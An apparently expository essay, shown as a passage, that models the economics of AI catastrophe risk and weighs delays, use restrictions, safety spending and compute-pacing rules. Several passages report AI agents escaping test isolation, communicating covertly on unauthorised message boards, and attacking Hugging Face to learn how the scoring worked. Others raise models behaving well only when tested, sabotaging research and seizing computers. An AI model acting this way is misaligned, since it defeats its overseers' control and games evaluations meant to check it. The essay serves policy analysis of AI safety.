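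In all these models, information is valuable because people can act on it afterwards. In Gans's model, society withdraws a harmful technology in the second period. Human extinction leaves no second period, so finding out by trial is useless if the trial causes the catastrophe. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Plaut, 2025) makes the same point about AI systems that learn by trial and error. Standard methods encourage a system to try unfamiliar actions because they may turn out well, but a self-driving car can't make up for a fatal crash by driving better later. In Plaut's model, the learner can do nothing and receive a safe payoff of zero. Society has no perfectly safe choice, since state risk continues while it waits.

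Smaller harms can still give a warning, but only if they are more likely when a catastrophe is coming. Suppose people think a technology has a 20 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. Suppose also that the chance of a visible smaller accident beforehand is 60 percent if the technology will cause a catastrophe and 30 percent if it won't. An accident then raises the probability of catastrophe to 33 percent, and its absence lowers the probability to 12.5 percent. If accidents are equally likely in both cases, the probability stays at 20 percent whether or not one occurs.

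By this standard, ordinary AI errors are weak evidence about extinction risk. A chatbot's bad legal advice is almost no evidence of whether a much more capable system would resist control. The OpenAI agents that broke out of a test environment in July 2026 are better evidence, because escaping from control is part of how such a catastrophe might happen. Even so, the next system may fail in a different way, or behave well in tests because it can tell it is being tested.

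The absence of harm is even weaker evidence. Koh and Sanguanmoo, writing a month before that incident, judged the 2023 open letter premature in hindsight, because more powerful systems had not caused significant harm and building them had taught people a great deal. Their point is fair about the systems that existed then. But if a catastrophe requires much more capable systems, λ is zero for today's systems, and years without harm from them should not change anyone's belief about the later ones.

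In *Acting in the Darkness*, Guillouet and Martimort (2026) study environmental damage with an unknown tipping point. They use the term "pseudo-learning" for the inference that having survived so far is good news about where the tipping point lies. For AI, this inference supports continued use of systems like those people have used for some time, but it offers much less reassurance about a large step beyond them.

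Even surviving at a given level may not show that the level is safe. In Liski and Salanié's model (*Catastrophes, delays, and learning*, 2026), trying a new level can trigger a catastrophe that arrives after a delay of unknown length, so one may already be under way. They find that it can be best to stop experimenting for a time and resume later.

Delays of this kind are a reason to care about the pace of development as well as the rules on use. Suppose the consequences of a new generation of AI take two years on average to appear. If developers build a new generation every six months, people are waiting for the results of about four generations at any time. If they build one every two years, people are waiting for the results of about one. The slower pace lets developers learn more from each generation before they build the next, as long as the delay doesn't depend on the pace. Strict rules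 on release would have the same effect only if the danger comes from release and not from training or internal use.

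## What each decision costs in lost or delayed benefits

Slower development delays the benefits of every later level of technology, and a permanent halt forfeits them. Strict rules leave part of the existing technology unused, so people miss its benefits for as long as the rules last.

Suppose technology allows 100 units of consumption a year today, and this amount grows by 2 units each year. One society stops development for five years and then resumes at the old speed. Another develops on schedule but permanently limits consumption to ten elevenths of what its technology allows. A third stops development permanently.

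| Year | Possible consumption | Five-year delay | Permanent restriction | Permanent halt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 110 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 55 | 210 | 200 | 191 | 100 |
| 105 | 310 | 300 | 282 | 100 |

In year 5, all three societies lose 10 units. A century later, the society with the delay still loses 10 units a year, while the one with the restriction loses 28 and the one with the halt loses 210.

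A delay and a restriction don't always have such different effects. If technology grows by a steady 2 percent a year, a five-year delay makes people 9.4 percent poorer at every later date, as would a permanent rule that cuts consumption by 9.4 percent. At 10 percent growth, the same delay makes them 38 percent poorer, so people who expect AI to speed up growth have more to lose by waiting.

The difference is clearest for a benefit with a natural limit, such as a cure. If a cure would save a million lives a year, delaying it by one year would result in a million deaths in total. A rule that keeps the cure from a tenth of patients would result in 100,000 deaths a year, and would do more harm than the delay if it lasted more than ten years.

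### How much risk faster growth can justify

Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, asks how large a risk of extinction such benefits can justify. In his first model, each year of using advanced AI raises consumption by 10 percent and carries a 1 percent chance of extinction. He says he made up these risk figures to illustrate the trade-off. Society chooses only how long to use the AI, so the model treats the pace of progress and use of the technology as a single decision.

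The answer depends on v, the value of a year of life measured in years of consumption. Jones puts a year of an average American's life at about $250,000 and yearly consumption at about $40,000, which makes v about 6. With growth g and yearly risk δ, another year of AI brings a gain of g and an expected loss of δ · v. Society should therefore stop when

v = g/δ

With these numbers, that happens when v reaches 10. The value of life rises as people get richer, at a rate that depends on γ, the curvature of utility. At γ = 1 (log utility), every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being.

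| γ | Years of using the AI | Consumption afterwards | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 times today's | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 times | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 times | 2% |

If the yearly risk is 2 percent instead of 1, g/δ is 5. The value of life, v, already exceeds that, so society should not use the AI at all, whatever the curvature. Since v rises with consumption, the model also implies that poorer people should accept more risk than richer ones.

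### Why wealth is worth little against survival

In Jones's model, well-being has an upper limit when γ is above 1. With γ = 2 and today's v of 6, a person's yearly well-being is 7 − 1/c, where c is consumption relative to today and being dead counts as zero. Well-being is therefore 6 today, and even infinite wealth would raise it by only 1, while extinction would lower it by 6.

If consumption would otherwise stay at today's level forever, infinite wealth would justify at most a one in seven chance of extinction. But ordinary growth of 2 percent a year would provide some of the same gain without AI. In Jones's second model it provides half, once he discounts the future, so the acceptable risk falls to 7.1 percent.

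In that second model, society takes a single risk when it adopts the AI. Without AI, consumption grows by 2 percent a year and 1 percent of people die each year. The table shows the largest extinction risk a planner would accept for different benefits.

| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth, half the mortality | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption, half the mortality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
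| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

Longer lives make much larger risks acceptable because extra years, unlike extra consumption, don't lose value as people get richer. Jones discounts the future at 1 percent a year and adds a 1 percent annual chance of dying, so the future is worth about 50 years of present life. If mortality halves, the future is worth about 67 years, and that gain alone justifies a risk of 25 percent.

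This result holds only if the longer lives depend on the dangerous AI. If less capable systems could produce the same cures, a planner could have most of the benefit without taking that risk. Jones also treats a 10 percent chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10 percent of the population. He notes that many people would disagree, and their view would lower the acceptable risks.

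Both of his models also leave out the possibility that waiting makes AI safer. In a forum post on *The AI Dilemma*, Houlden (2024) extended the analysis to pauses. After finding an error in the code in August 2025, he reported that pausing for some time is best in certain cases.

### When a planner would refuse to build the technology

Growiec and Prettner reach a much more cautious answer in *The Economics of p(doom)*. They study transformative AI, meaning AI that can do every economically valuable task better than people. In their main case, they assume γ = 1.5, a discount rate of 3 percent and growth of 30 percent a year once AI runs the economy.

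In that case, the planner accepts an immediate extinction risk of at most 0.28 percent. If extinction is certain but comes later, the planner builds the AI only if humanity would survive at least another 196 years. If AI brings a continuing hazard that rises as people get richer, the planner refuses to build it unless that hazard is extremely small. With γ = 2, the planner refuses even a 0.003 percent risk of immediate extinction.

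These limits are so low mainly because of how Growiec and Prettner value life. Their results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times the amount at which life would be no better than death. That makes a year of life worth more than 400 years of consumption, compared with 6 in Jones's model. Using Jones's value in their main case, and leaving curvature, discount rate and growth unchanged, raises the acceptable immediate risk from 0.28 percent to about 16 percent.

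Jones's value comes from what US policymakers assume when they set safety rules, so it is the better guide to how people trade money against small risks of death, but it may understate how much they would give up to prevent extinction. The 0.28 percent figure depends heavily on this one assumption, which matters when the figure is cited as a limit for AI policy.

### Spending money on safety instead

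As a third option, a government can pay for research and safeguards without delaying AI or restricting its use. In *How much should we spend to reduce A.I.’s existential risk?*, Jones (2025) takes the development of AI as given and calculates how much such spending is worth.

US agencies value a life at about $10 million when they set safety rules. At that value, avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year of GDP per capita. If the danger lies within the next two decades, spending about 5 percent of GDP a year could be justified, provided the money reduces the risk effectively enough.

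Jones's main example assumes a 1 percent risk of extinction over ten years and that spending can remove at most half of it. Spending an entire year's GDP would lower the total risk to 0.75 percent. Even when safety is this expensive, the best policy is to spend 15.8 percent of GDP a year, or 8.3 percent if the initial risk is 0.5 percent.

Jones then ran 10 million simulations with different values for the risk, the effectiveness of spending and the value of life. In 65 percent of them, the best policy was to spend at least 1 percent of GDP a year, and in 33 percent it was to spend nothing. Spending nothing is best when the risk is very low or money does little to reduce it. In the main example, spending nothing would be best if the initial risk were 0.1 percent. These percentages depend on the ranges of values he chose, so they are not the probability that the spending is worthwhile.

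Jones emphasises in the published chapter that the case for spending 1 percent of GDP to reduce AI risk doesn't depend on valuing future generations. Spending that much for a decade is much cheaper than delaying all technology by a year, which at 2 percent growth costs about 2 percent of consumption in every later year. Delaying only AI would also cost less than delaying all technology.

A single policy could both slow AI development and fund safety research. In slides from August 2025, Jones says that spending about $100 billion a year to reduce the risk, a third of a percent of US GDP, is straightforward to justify. He suggests that effective approaches might include slowing down while investing in safety research, or concentrating on narrow AI for purposes such as medicine. He also asks whether governments should tax AI chips to pay for the research. Such a tax would probably also slow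 development by making computing power more expensive.

### People who die before the cures arrive

The most serious objection to delay is that people will die while they wait. Amodei argues for a slower pace even though he believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. His father died of a disease that became curable only a few years later.

Bostrom estimates that 170,000 people die each day. He supposes that superintelligence could extend people's average remaining life from 40 years to 1,400 by keeping everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old. Launching it immediately would then raise average life expectancy as long as the risk of it killing everyone was below 97 percent. If it added only 20 years to people's lives, the risk would have to be below 33 percent.

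These limits come from comparing launching now with never launching, so they are arguments against a permanent halt. They are weak arguments against a delay, since people who survive the delay can still receive the treatment.

About 170,000 people die each day, which is about 62 million a year, or 0.8 percent of the world's population. Even if superintelligence would prevent all these deaths, delaying it by a year would save as many present lives as it lost if the delay lowered the probability of extinction by roughly 0.8 percentage points. In Gan's scenario, a one-month delay at the start lowers the probability by more than that, but only because the scenario assumes that safety research is very productive. If a year's delay makes AI no safer, no reduction in risk offsets the deaths during that year.

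The number of deaths also depends on whether existing AI can do much of the medical work. Slower development of the most capable systems doesn't stop researchers from using existing models, but strict rules on use might. Faster medical progress with these models would also make waiting less deadly. Bostrom gives the example of medicine that cuts age-related decline by 90 percent within five years, without superintelligence. Waiting 50 years would then expose people to a smaller risk of death than waiting ten years does now.

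Old or seriously ill people may not live to benefit from a later launch, while a healthy 20-year-old can wait much longer. People with a poor quality of life also have less to lose from an early launch. Bostrom adds that a policy that prioritises the worst off should therefore favour earlier dates. The people who decide on AI policy are mostly neither very ill nor very poor, so they may underestimate how much a delay harms others.

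All of this counts only people already alive. In a reply to a reader, Bostrom wrote that he would not argue that this is the correct moral view, or the one he would endorse all things considered. His paper also mentions his 2003 finding that even very long delays can be best if they reduce existential risk and future generations count too.

### Future generations and the discount rate

A short delay is a small loss for future generations. A person born 500 years from now will hardly care whether a technology arrived in 2035 or 2040, but will not exist if humanity dies out first. A permanent halt is a much greater loss because it affects every later generation.

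The next table shows the share of the future's total value lost under each policy, using Jones's well-being formula with γ = 2 and ordinary growth of 2 percent a year. The restriction permanently reduces consumption by 9.4 percent, the same share that people lose after the five-year delay.

| Discount rate per year | Five-year delay | Permanent restriction | Permanent halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 0.95% | 1.1% | 5.2% |
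| 1% | 0.49% | 0.52% | 10% |
| 0.1% | 0.07% | 0.07% | 14% |

A policy is worth the benefits it loses or delays if it raises the chance of surviving an immediate catastrophe by slightly more than the percentage shown. At a discount rate of 0.1 percent, an increase of less than a tenth of a percent is enough to justify a five-year delay, while a halt needs an increase of about 16 percent, for example from 80 percent to 93 percent.

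The restriction does little harm at low discount rates only because later generations in this example are so rich that they hardly notice the lost consumption. That isn't true of rules that cause deaths. A rule that permanently reduces total years of life by 1 percent lowers the future's value by 1 percent at every discount rate, so someone who cares about future generations should object to it far more than to a short delay.

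A low discount rate has a different effect on someone who counts only people alive today. If launching superintelligence now carries a 50 percent risk, and safety research reduces that risk by 1 percent of its value each year, the best choice in Bostrom's basic model is to launch at once when there is no discounting. At a discount rate of 3 percent, the best choice is to wait 29 years. People with low discount rates put more value on the extra centuries that superintelligence could add to their lives, and they might die waiting for it. So two people who both care a lot about the distant future can disagree about delay because only one of them counts people not yet born.

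Longer lives complicate the choice even for someone who counts everyone. In Jones's example of infinite consumption with γ = 2, lowering the discount rate reduces the acceptable risk of extinction from 7.1 percent to 3.1 percent if mortality stays the same, but raises it from 30 percent to 91 percent if AI halves mortality.

This is partly because Jones keeps the birth rate fixed, so lower mortality makes the population grow faster forever. In a simpler example with a fixed number of births, doubling everyone's lifespan doubles the population, and a planner who gives every year of life equal weight would accept a risk of up to 50 percent. But both examples assume that a society that refuses the AI never gets the longer lives. If it could have them a few decades later at a much lower risk, a planner who cares about future generations should wait.

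Such a planner would worry most about a delay that never ends. At a discount rate of 0.1 percent, a 1 percent chance that a five-year delay becomes permanent adds an expected loss of 0.14 percent, twice the loss from the delay itself. Bostrom describes how a delay could become permanent without anyone choosing it. If the people in charge are always healthy enough to prefer waiting a few more decades, each new group of leaders may postpone the launch again. He thinks competition between developers would probably prevent this, but he is more concerned about it if one developer or an international body controls the timing.

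## How limits on use and limits on pace affect each other

The models so far mostly change one decision and hold the other fixed. A government can't always do that. Rules on existing systems may change how fast developers build the next ones, and limits on development may change how widely people use the systems they already have. The effect of a rule on cumulative risk H therefore has two parts:

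total change in H = change at an unchanged pace + change caused by a faster or slower pace

If the second part is zero, a government can judge a rule on use separately and add its effect to that of any limit on pace. If it is large, doing so may even get the direction of the total effect wrong.

### Harm before release

In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing how well its agents could break into software, some of them attacked Hugging Face. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, sent investigators to OpenAI's offices. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep isolated found a way to communicate, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Most of the agents that began looking for ways to cheat had received tasks that were accidentally impossible. The agents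 seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scoring worked, and less to steal answers.

A rule that starts at public release would not have covered the attack, because most of the activity came from a model that existed only inside the company. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), a summary by one of the investigators, attributes only about 5 percent of the activity to the other model involved, GPT-5.6 Sol. Even for that model, the rule would have applied to customers' access and not to the company's own tests.

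Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) noted that the investigation covered a single week. OpenAI has said that its agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May, so a rule that first applies when finished models are tested might also have come too late. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reported that METR had documented dozens of other incidents across all the major AI companies.

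If 40 percent of the hazard arises before release, a release rule that halves the other 60 percent lowers the total by 30 percent, and a complete ban on release lowers it by at most 60 percent. To reduce the hazard that arises before release, a government has to slow development or regulate training and internal use directly, for example by requiring better isolation of test environments.

### Models that help build their successors

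Developers also use unreleased models for research, so internal use affects the pace of development as well as the risk. In Gan's scenario, capability F rises at the speed

Ḟ = φ(F) · √R

where R is the compute that goes to capability research, and φ(F) is how productive that research is with the help of a model of capability F. This productivity rises tenfold over the takeoff period.

The formula does not include public release, so a release ban that leaves internal use and research compute alone would not change the 18-month takeoff period. If a rule on internal use required researchers to work throughout the period with the model they had at the start, the same formula gives a period of about 30 months. That rule would restrict the use of existing systems, but most of its effect would be on pace. Anthropic's 14-day wait before using a new frontier model for capabilities research is a very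 mild rule of this type.

The tenfold rise is an assumption. If models help research less than that, restricting their internal use slows development less. A ban on public release alone has no direct effect on pace, so a company can still use its most capable systems to develop their successors while no one else has access to them.

### Money and compute

A release ban can indirectly change the pace of AI development, because customers pay for a developer's compute and use a large part of it. A developer that loses customers has less money to buy chips, but it can use the chips that served those customers for research.

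Suppose a strict rule halves customers' use in Gan's scenario, which frees 22.5 percent of all compute. If the developer moves that compute to capability research, the research share rises from 50 percent to 72.5 percent, a 1.45-fold increase. Because speed rises with the square root of research compute, capability then advances about 20 percent faster than it would have at the same capability level and date.

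The lost revenue has the opposite effect, because total compute grows more slowly if the developer can afford fewer chips. The table applies the formula to several growth rates. The first row uses the scenario's usual growth rate, which assumes that the lost revenue has no effect on growth.

| Total compute doubles every | Takeoff period if the freed compute stays idle | Takeoff period if it goes to capability research |
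|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 18 months | 16 months |
| 9 months | 20.7 months | 18.2 months |
| 12 months | 22.5 months | 19.6 months |

If the doubling time lengthens from six months to nine, the two effects roughly cancel. For almost ten months, the developer has more research compute than it would have had without the rule, and after that it has less. A strict rule may therefore speed up development at first and slow it down later. The loss of funding also depends on what investors expect. They may keep paying for chips if they think a release ban will last six months, but probably not if they think it's permanent.

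Some evidence suggests that developers can move compute in this way. Gan quotes a 2026 filing in which Anthropic describes its compute as "a single, fungible pool" for research, model development, customers and internal use. Anthropic also warns in the filing that some leased or dedicated infrastructure may not suit its needs if they change, so moving compute may be harder than the formula assumes.

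The speed-up is smaller if customers use less compute to begin with. According to the accounts mentioned earlier, customers use at most 27 percent of one leading developer's compute. If they use that much and capability research uses 68 percent, halving customers' use makes development only about 9 percent faster. The developer may still need customers' money to pay for the rest of its compute, and the accounts don't show how much investment changes when revenue falls.

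The risk also depends on what the developer does with the freed compute. In Gan's scenario, moving the 22.5 percent to capability research raises the probability of catastrophe from 75 percent to about 79 percent, while moving it to safety research lowers the probability to about 44 percent without delaying any capability. Neither figure includes the rule's direct effect on the safety of AI use. The gap is large enough that the developer's choice could easily matter more than that effect.

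Limits on pace also free compute. In one of Gan's calculations, developers cut capability research to 7.7 percent of compute and shift freed compute to customers, whose share rises from 45 percent to about 87 percent. People would get more out of existing systems, but criminals might too. A slowdown could therefore make rules against misuse more valuable.

### Capability that builds up before release

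If development continues while a government restricts release, the gap between the systems inside companies and those in public use grows. When the restriction ends, society may encounter several generations of progress at once.

A fixed delay for every model doesn't cause this by itself. If each model reaches the public three months late, people still get the same models in the same order and at the same intervals. But the gap between the public's newest model and the developer's depends on how fast capability is rising. At the end of Gan's takeoff period, when capability rises fastest, a three-month delay would leave the public with a model only halfway up the capability range when the developer already had the final one.

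The case for gradual release, which OpenAI calls iterative deployment, is that people and institutions adapt better to many small changes than to one large one. Schools can change their exams, companies can repair weak software, and legislators can see what they are regulating. Whether gradual release is safer depends on how the danger of a release grows with its size. Suppose capability rises by 20 points during a ban. If danger grows with the square of the size, a single release of all 20 points is four times as dangerous as four releases of 5 points. If danger is proportional to size, the two are equally dangerous. If it grows with the square root of size, the single release is half as dangerous, perhaps because society has to adjust only once.

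Critics of gradual release argue that each release brings in revenue and encourages rivals, so it may speed up the development that society is trying to adapt to. Adapting to weaker systems may also not prepare society for a system that resists control. The argument for gradual release is much stronger for harms such as fraud or disruption at work than for a catastrophe that begins on a developer's own computers.

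A pause in development lets compute accumulate, which speeds up development afterward. If the developer in Gan's scenario stops for the first 12 months and then returns to its usual research share, the formula gives about 11 months for the remaining development instead of 18, so the year-long pause delays the final model by only about five months. Gan's learn-then-replay policy avoids this acceleration.

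Slower development and gradual release work fairly well together because slower development keeps each step in capability small, even when testing takes a long time. Fast development with slow release produces the largest gap in capability.

### When one developer slows down alone

Developers respond to each other, so a rule that applies to one of them can change how fast the others move. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, model firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. A firm that slows down alone would make its own AGI safer, but a less careful rival becomes more likely to reach AGI first. If the industry's total resources are fixed, adding firms increases both speed and the risk once AGI arrives. In a large enough market, firms race even though they expect achieving AGI to leave them worse off.

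*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models a race between three developers. Each bears only a third of the hazard that its speed adds, but arriving earlier improves its chance of winning a commercial prize. Without a common rule, they race at full speed. A common rule that maximised their joint payoff would lengthen the takeoff period from 18 months to 69 and lower the probability of catastrophe from 75 percent to 6 percent.

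If only one developer adopts that rule, its two rivals cut capability research from 50 percent of compute to 35, and the probability of catastrophe falls to 57 percent. That reduction is about 27 percent of what the rule achieves when all three developers adopt it. The benefit is substantial if the assumptions hold, but the restrained developer gives up most of its chance at the prize. Gan chose the strength of the contest to make racing developers spend half their compute on capability research, so the result isn't evidence of how strongly actual companies compete.

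Rivals might also respond to restraint with restraint. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model two firms that can change their development speed at any time. A safety threshold, such as the state of safety research, rises at a steady rate g, which is below each firm's top speed of 1. There is no hazard while both firms stay at or below the threshold, but if either exceeds it, a disaster may end both firms' profits. Profit grows at rate α with a firm's own capability and shrinks at rate β with its rival's.

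Suppose the hazard above the threshold is a constant λ. If λ is below (1 − g)(α − β), the danger is too small for the firms to keep pace with safety permanently. If λ is above (1 − g)α, keeping pace is an equilibrium, meaning that neither firm gains by changing its behaviour alone, and a permanent race isn't. Between these two values, both are equilibria. With g = 0.5, α = 2 and β = 1, the values are 0.5 and 1.

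Between the limits, the result of slowing down depends on what the rival does next. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a leader that slows down against a rival that always races gets about 1.5 percent less than if it had raced too. If the rival instead stops racing once it has caught up, the same slowdown leads to permanent safety.

Cooperation also depends on how quickly firms notice each other's choices. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms in a setting where the danger comes only from developing technology and a firm that stops can't start again. When the risk is high enough, each firm wants to stop only if the other does. If each sees immediately when the other stops, both stop by a definite level of technology, but if they find out too slowly, there are equilibria in which neither ever stops and disaster is certain.

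A country's main worry is a foreign rival. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the follower is six months behind and initially gets 81 percent of its progress from knowledge that spreads from the leader. If the leader halts, the follower needs 12 months to catch up, because it has less to learn from the leader as the gap closes. With as much compute as the leader, it needs only 4.4 months. A country that slows down alone therefore has limited time to make its systems safer or reach an agreement.

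Slowing down alone can even raise worldwide risk. In the same scenario, a monthly risk ceiling lowers the probability of a catastrophe from the leading country's own AI but raises the global probability. The ceiling delays the leader mostly near the end, when the follower can catch up at a high and dangerous level of capability. The scenario also assumes that the follower's safety research is half as productive as the leader's, so the result depends partly on who the rival is.

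### When one country restricts use alone

A country that restricts the use of AI doesn't necessarily fall behind, since its developers may move compute from customers to research. If they lose much revenue, though, their rivals gain ground. In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, giving every firm fewer resources always delays the expected arrival of AGI, but it can raise or lower the risk once AGI arrives, depending on the size of the market. A rule that leaves AI companies with fewer resources can therefore delay AGI and still make it more dangerous.

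A rule's effect on the incentive to race depends on which profits it reduces. In both of Fudenberg and Koh's models, a tax that takes the same percentage of profit at every level of capability leaves the incentive unchanged, because the ratio of profits between more and less capable systems stays the same. Rules that are stricter for more capable systems reduce the incentive. In the example with a constant hazard of 0.9, if such rules lowered α from 2 to 1.5, the limits would fall to 0.25 and 0.75, and a permanent race would no longer be an equilibrium. This supports Amodei's hope that a checkpoint at release could slow development, provided it applies to all the main competitors. If only one country adopts it, foreign firms have as much reason to race as before.

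Release rules can also make a slowdown harder to sustain. Fudenberg and Koh consider a case in which a firm sees its rival's models only after a fixed lag between development and deployment. A firm that secretly speeds up during the lag gains a lead before its rival can respond. In the same example, with α at 2, cooperation survives only if the lag is short enough, and the longest lag that allows it is about six sevenths shorter when the hazard is 0.6 than when it is 0.9.

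A long testing period before release would lengthen this lag unless outsiders could see what companies have already built. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that evaluators working inside the companies could report progress earlier. Their result assumes that only deployed models create profit and risk. The Hugging Face attack contradicts the assumption about risk, but firms still have an incentive to hide progress if unreleased models help them get ahead.

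Secrecy also affects pace, in a way that depends on who the rivals are. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the follower would need about 20 months to catch a halted leader, instead of 12, if release restrictions stopped all knowledge from reaching it. This gives a country that restricts release more time to slow down. Among domestic competitors, however, Gan finds that publishing every capability result immediately would end the race, because nobody could get ahead. Gan leaves foreign rivals out of that calculation, and actual publication is never that complete or fast.

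Even required safeguards can make developers move faster. In Gan's model, when safety research rises from 5 to 25 percent of compute at all three companies, they respond by increasing capability research from 50 to 75 percent. The probability of catastrophe falls from 75 percent to about 54 percent, but it would have fallen to about 46 percent if they had kept capability research at 50 percent. The response is probably stronger than it would be at real companies, because the companies in the model lose nothing by taking compute away from customers.

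### Which effects can be added up

A government can account for harm before release by adding it to the total. It can estimate the hazard from training, internal use and public use, and work out how much each rule reduces each one. A release rule that leaves internal use, research compute and revenue unchanged doesn't alter the pace of development, so its effect can be added to that of a slowdown. The same is true of a short, fixed testing delay when progress is steady and rivals can see each other's work.

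The effects of measures have to be added in H, because how many percentage points a measure takes off the probability depends on how much risk there was before.

Evaluating limits on use and limits on pace separately is misleading when a rule on use changes what developers do next. Such rules include limits on using models for AI research, rules that move large amounts of compute or money, long release bans during rapid development, and rules that alter a race. Suppose a use rule removes a tenth of the hazard at every capability level in Gan's scenario, but also moves half of customers' compute to capability research. The probability of catastrophe stays at about 75 percent. The rule would have to remove more than about 11 percent of the hazard to reduce that probability at all. If the freed compute went to safety research instead, the rule would reduce it a great deal.

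## Rules that would limit the pace of development

To slow AI development, a government has to either restrict what developers use to make progress, such as computing power or the help of their own models, or limit what they may build. In a July 2026 letter, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to build the capacity to slow automated AI research through international coordination, according to a report by the think tank IFP. About a week later, the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* described four rules that the United States could adopt without waiting for other countries: a pause, minimum shares of compute for customers and for safety research, a ban on using recent models for AI research, and a cap on risk.

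### Pausing, or rationing compute

A pause would stop companies from improving their most capable models, including models that only their own staff use. The government could enforce it by requiring companies to use all their compute to run existing models for outside customers. Auditors would then mainly have to check that the chips serve those customers. Companies could still generate training data for use after the pause, and their engineers could keep making existing models cheaper to run. The AI Futures Project sees a pause as a stopgap until the government can enforce a rule that allows some training.

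The AI Futures Project gives an example of such a rule, under which companies spend at least 70 percent of their compute on customers and at least 25 percent on published safety research, leaving at most 5 percent for capability research. In Gan's scenario, the speed of capability research rises with the square root of the compute spent on it, so cutting its share of compute from 50 percent to 5 would reduce its speed to about a third, at the same capability level and date. The AI Futures Project assumes that the safety research would also advance capability as much as spending another 5 percent of compute on capability research. The speed would then fall to a little under half.

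The proposal bans two ways a company could get around the customer share. The company could have another firm generate training data with the company's models and then buy the data back, or it could train on its customers' conversations.

The share of compute reserved for safety research is harder to police, because most research probably improves both safety and capability. The AI Futures Project would therefore have auditors check instead whether the company publishes its code and results. A company that used this compute for capability research would then have to fund the work itself and share the results with its competitors. But safety researchers may avoid working with the company's best methods, because publication would reveal them. The proposal starts with a 5 percent share, allows some redactions, and raises the share once the arrangement works.

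Some leakage from safety work into capability may be tolerable. In Gan's *Agreements Have a Clock*, a year-long pause kept almost nine tenths of its benefit when a fifth of the compute nominally used for safety advanced capability.

In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) explain how auditors could check such shares. A company logs every job on its chips, including who started it and what code or data it used. It converts the compute from different chips into a common unit, separates capability work from everything else, and publishes the shares, perhaps every two weeks. Any job that improves capability counts as capability work, even if it also improves safety. The company also describes a random sample of about 30 projects that it did not count as capability work. In their example, pacing reduces capability research from about two thirds of compute to 20 percent.

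Dean and Larsen concede that this basic version wouldn't hold up if a company were under strong pressure to cheat. They worry most about work on outside computers that the log misses, and about capability research labeled as something else. Both can happen without anyone lying. They think auditors could limit the error to about 6 percent with additional measures.

If the 6 percent error is a share of all the company's compute, it matters more under a stricter limit. A company limited to 20 percent could be using 26 percent, which by Gan's formula would make it about 14 percent faster than the limit allows. A company limited to 5 percent could be using 11 percent, which would make it almost 50 percent faster.

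### Keeping the newest models out of AI research

The AI Futures Project's third rule would let companies do AI research only with models that finished training at least nine months earlier. Like other limits on internal use, it would mainly slow how fast companies build new systems. Customers would probably get a new model before the company's own researchers could use it, so society would have more time to respond. The rule would also delay the point at which a model could sabotage research or train its successor to share its aims.

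A nine-month lag slows development only slightly if nine-month-old models are almost as useful as new ones, but it slows development a lot if each generation greatly speeds up AI research. People who doubt that AI will soon accelerate its own development would therefore lose little by accepting the rule. The lag allows faster progress than fixed compute shares do at low capability levels, and slower progress at high ones.

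To enforce a limit on using models for AI research, auditors would have to examine what a model is doing and decide whether it counts. An exemption for safety research would make that harder, since companies could relabel their work. Better models would also accumulate unused, so a company that broke the rule could speed up suddenly.

### A cap on risk

Under the fourth rule, outside assessors with employee-level access would estimate how much existential risk each company's plans involve. The suggested limit is 1 percent per company per month. A company could meet this limit by slowing down or by adding safeguards, such as monitoring its AI agents more closely, withdrawing a model that misbehaves, or choosing a design that is less efficient but easier to control. With good enough safeguards, it could continue at full speed.

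The 1 percent figure follows from the same AI Futures Project estimates that Gan uses, of an 18-month takeoff and a risk that regulation could lower from 75 percent to about 40 percent. If three leading companies each add 1 percent of risk a month for 18 months, the cumulative risk is H = 0.54, or a probability of about 42 percent.

As with Gan's ceiling, though, the total risk depends on how long the takeoff lasts. Over 30 months at the same monthly risk, H is 0.9 and the probability of catastrophe is 59 percent. To keep the total at 40 percent, the government would have to lower the cap as the takeoff got longer. The AI Futures Project itself calls 1 percent enormously high and compares it with the US aviation regulator's limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight-hours.

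The risk cap also requires estimates that nobody yet knows how to make well. METR's existing risk report on AI companies contains no numerical estimate of risk. Companies would press assessors for low figures, and a government could use high ones to punish a company it disliked. A limit on compute share is easier to apply equally to everyone. In August, the AI Futures Project called a well-run risk cap its best guess at the ideal system, but by December Lifland was arguing for caps on research compute instead.

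The group is confident that strong limits should begin around the time companies would rather dismiss all their human software engineers than give up AI. Its members' median forecasts of when this will happen range from 2027 to 2030. They disagree about whether to begin strong limits now, but all favour trying milder ones immediately.

### Amodei's steps and principles

In his September essay, Amodei gave two reasons for slowing AI development. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it had become better at helping to build its successors. He also feared that a group of agents as badly misaligned as those that attacked Hugging Face, but more capable, could take over computers across the internet within six to twelve months.

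Amodei thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because researchers could not have learned much about controlling stronger models from the weak ones of that time. He believes they can learn a great deal from current models, so they could now use the extra time.

His plan had three steps. AI companies would give outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, and democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones. Only the second step limits the pace of companies in democratic countries. The evaluators would check whether companies keep to the limits, and the third step would extend coordination to rivals such as China. The second step also needs government support because some agreements between companies are legally difficult.

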